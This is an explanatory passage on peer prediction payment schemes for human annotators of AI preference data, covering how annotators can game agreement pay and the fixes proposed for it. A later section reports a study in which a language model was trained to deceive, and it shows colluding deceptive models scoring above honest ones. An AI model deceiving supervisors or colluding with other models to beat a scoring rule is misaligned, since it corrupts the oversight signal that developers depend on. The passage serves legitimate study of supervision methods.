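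Agreement pay can also tempt a person to lie when everyone else is honest. Suppose annotators label single answers as safe or harmful, 90 per cent are safe, and everyone is again right 80 per cent of the time. An annotator who judges an answer harmful should expect a colleague to say "harmful" only 38 per cent of the time, because harmful answers are so rare that the annotator's own judgement is probably mistaken. Reporting "safe" is more likely to earn the payment, and if annotators do that, the developer loses the rare warnings it most needs.

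In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a rule that fixes both problems. It gives an annotator a point for agreeing with a colleague on a task, then subtracts a point if the annotator's answer on that task matches the colleague's answer on a *different* task. Agreement across different tasks can't come from judging them well, so it measures how often two people would agree anyway. In the balanced example, honest annotators earn an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points per task, while two people who always say "A" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

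The rule also rewards warnings, even though they are rare. An annotator who reports "harmful" matches the colleague's label on the same answer 38 per cent of the time and on a different answer 26 per cent of the time, a gain of about 0.12 points. Reporting "safe" instead would lose as much.

The table gives the average score when two annotators follow the same strategy on pairs where A and B are equally likely to be better and equally likely to be longer.

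| What both annotators do | Agree on the same pair | Agree across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Judge honestly, but a shared bias makes each wrong 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

At the speeds and wages used earlier, reading a pair of answers takes about 32 cents' worth of an annotator's time. A careful annotator would earn an average of 0.18 points per pair, so a point would have to be worth about $1.78 to cover that time. Over 100 pairs, the annotator would expect a bonus of $32, but luck would typically move that by about $12.

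The incentive also depends on how carefully colleagues read. If they read only 60 per cent of pairs carefully and guess on the rest, the careful annotator's average falls to 0.11 points, worth 19 cents, which no longer covers the effort. That annotator may then start guessing too, which lowers everyone else's score.

Provenance helps here because the rule needs stable identifiers and unaltered labels. Annotators also can't copy each other's labels if they each commit to a signed hash of their own before seeing anyone else's. Sybil accounts would still undermine the rule. If one person ran 20 of a project's 100 accounts, each of those accounts would be paired with another of theirs about 19 per cent of the time.

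### Asking people to predict each other

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, works even with a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent choose B and the typical prediction was 20 per cent, a person who chose B earns ln(30/20), or 0.41, while one who chose A earns ln(70/80), or −0.13. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

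Honest answers earn more in this scheme because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who prefer B therefore predict more support for B than others do, and expect its actual support to exceed the group's average prediction. Unlike payment for agreement, the serum can reward a minority view, which suits questions about a community's opinions. But the proof assumes a large group whose members would all draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Asking for a prediction with every label would also add considerable work.

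### When only the total matters

Most peer prediction rules guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. Platforms often attach other consequences to scores, such as a bonus above a threshold or dismissal below one, and honesty may then not be an annotator's best strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this problem arises when two annotators share only two tasks.

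With the numbers above and a rule like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, an honest annotator's average score over the two tasks is 1 about 23 per cent of the time, −1 about 5 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. Someone who always answers "A" scores 0 every time. If the platform dismisses anyone with a negative score, always answering "A" is safer, although honesty earns more on average.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, that an honest annotator is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach whatever threshold the platform chooses, provided the other annotators are honest. Any rule with bounded scores can meet this requirement if the platform turns the final score into a lottery ticket for a fixed prize, with a higher score giving a better chance of winning. But a single win or loss is very weak evidence of how carefully someone worked.

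Zhang and colleagues' better solution, *enforced agreement*, fixes in advance how many times each answer must appear. Suppose the target for 100 tasks is 50 "A"s and 50 "B"s. If an annotator says "A" 60 times, the scoring software changes ten of those at random to "B" and then pays for simple agreement. Saying "A" every time no longer helps, because the software changes half the answers at random and agreement falls to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule meets their stronger requirement when there are two possible answers and annotators' judgements are positively correlated.

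They tested it in a simulation with 50 simulated workers and 500 tasks, based on real labels of chemical compounds. Combined with a threshold bonus, enforced agreement produced a given level of effort for less money than any other rule they tried. The guarantee generally fails with three possible answers, so adding a "tie" option could break it. It also doesn't cover contests that reward whoever ranks highest.

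### Cheap signals

All these guarantees concern one person who departs from honesty while the others stay honest. If everybody departs together, the results can be very different, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016). Annotators can coordinate on any feature that is quick to see and differs from task to task. In the table, two people who both pick the longer answer earn 0.50 points, nearly three times as much as two honest annotators.

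Annotators don't have to conspire to coordinate their answers. If an annotator suspects that colleagues are just picking the longer answer, they can expect to earn less by reading carefully. Suppose the longer answer is better on 60 per cent of pairs. A careful annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time will pick the longer answer 56 per cent of the time and earn 0.06 points, while the skimmers earn 0.50. Annotators can coordinate even better by using the same chatbot, because its choices also look sensible to a reviewer.

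Gao and colleagues propose comparing some reports with a trusted evaluator's. They found that a platform that can do this no longer needs peer prediction. Checking a random share of tasks and paying a flat rate for the rest gave stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than a large class of peer prediction rules that used the same evaluator. But expert review detects carelessness poorly for close pairs.

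Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had people play a repeated online game in which each player saw a private signal and was asked to report it. Under peer prediction payments, players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information. Without those payments, most told the truth. Honesty took no more effort than lying in that game, so players didn't need to be paid to make an effort.

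*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reports a more encouraging result. It tested several financial and social incentives on workers who analysed a website's content. The schemes that improved accuracy combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. Most others had little effect. However, these workers did not play a repeated game in which they could discover a shortcut. Annotators who spend months on one project and talk in chat groups are more like the players in *Trick or Treat*.

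### Peer prediction for language models

Language models can't yet be assumed to answer honestly either, and researchers have tried similar rules on them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) scored a model's answer by how much it helped a second, often much smaller model predict a third model's answer. If the second model gives the third model's answer a probability of one eighth before reading the first model's answer and one half afterwards, the first model scores ln(4), or about 1.39. The idea is that an informative answer helps to predict other models' likely mistakes as well as their correct answers.

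Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then used these peer prediction scores to choose better and worse answers for a second round of training. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that computed the scores was about a sixtieth of the size. Small models asked to judge the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger.

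The method was much weaker on subjects without clear reasoning steps. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.66 across mathematics, science and engineering subjects, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the more accurate models tended to score lower. The method was also vulnerable to collusion. In one test with four models, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but when two or three models deceived, they scored better than the honest ones. In another test, a smaller scoring model resisted collusion better. A platform could score annotators' written reasons in the same way.

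### Shared information and shared bias

Peer prediction rewards information that annotators have in common, which may include a bias. The last row of the table shows two annotators whom flattery misleads on 80 per cent of pairs. They earn the same as two who are right on 80 per cent, because the payment depends only on how their answers match.

An annotator who recognises the flattery and always chooses the correct answer does worse, agreeing with such a colleague on only 20 per cent of pairs and scoring −0.30. Always choosing the flattering answer earns +0.30, so if the annotator knows what the colleague will do, the rule rewards switching from a true label to a false one.

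Annotators with minority tastes lose out in the same way. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer short answers, 30 per cent prefer detailed ones, and everyone reports honestly, then on pairs where length decides the preference, annotators in the majority earn an average of 0.20 points and those in the minority lose 0.20. A pseudonym does not prevent this, because the penalty is applied to the annotator's number. When annotators are supposed to represent the public, such a rule would penalise some of them for doing so.

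A developer could limit these payments to questions of fact and mix in gold pairs where the flattering answer is false and the key rewards the correction. If a tenth of the pairs were of this kind and each correct choice on them earned 3 points, an annotator who always chose the correction would gain 0.30 points per pair overall from the gold pairs but lose 0.54 on the rest. The bonus would have to be nearly twice as large for choosing the correction to earn more than choosing the flattering answer.
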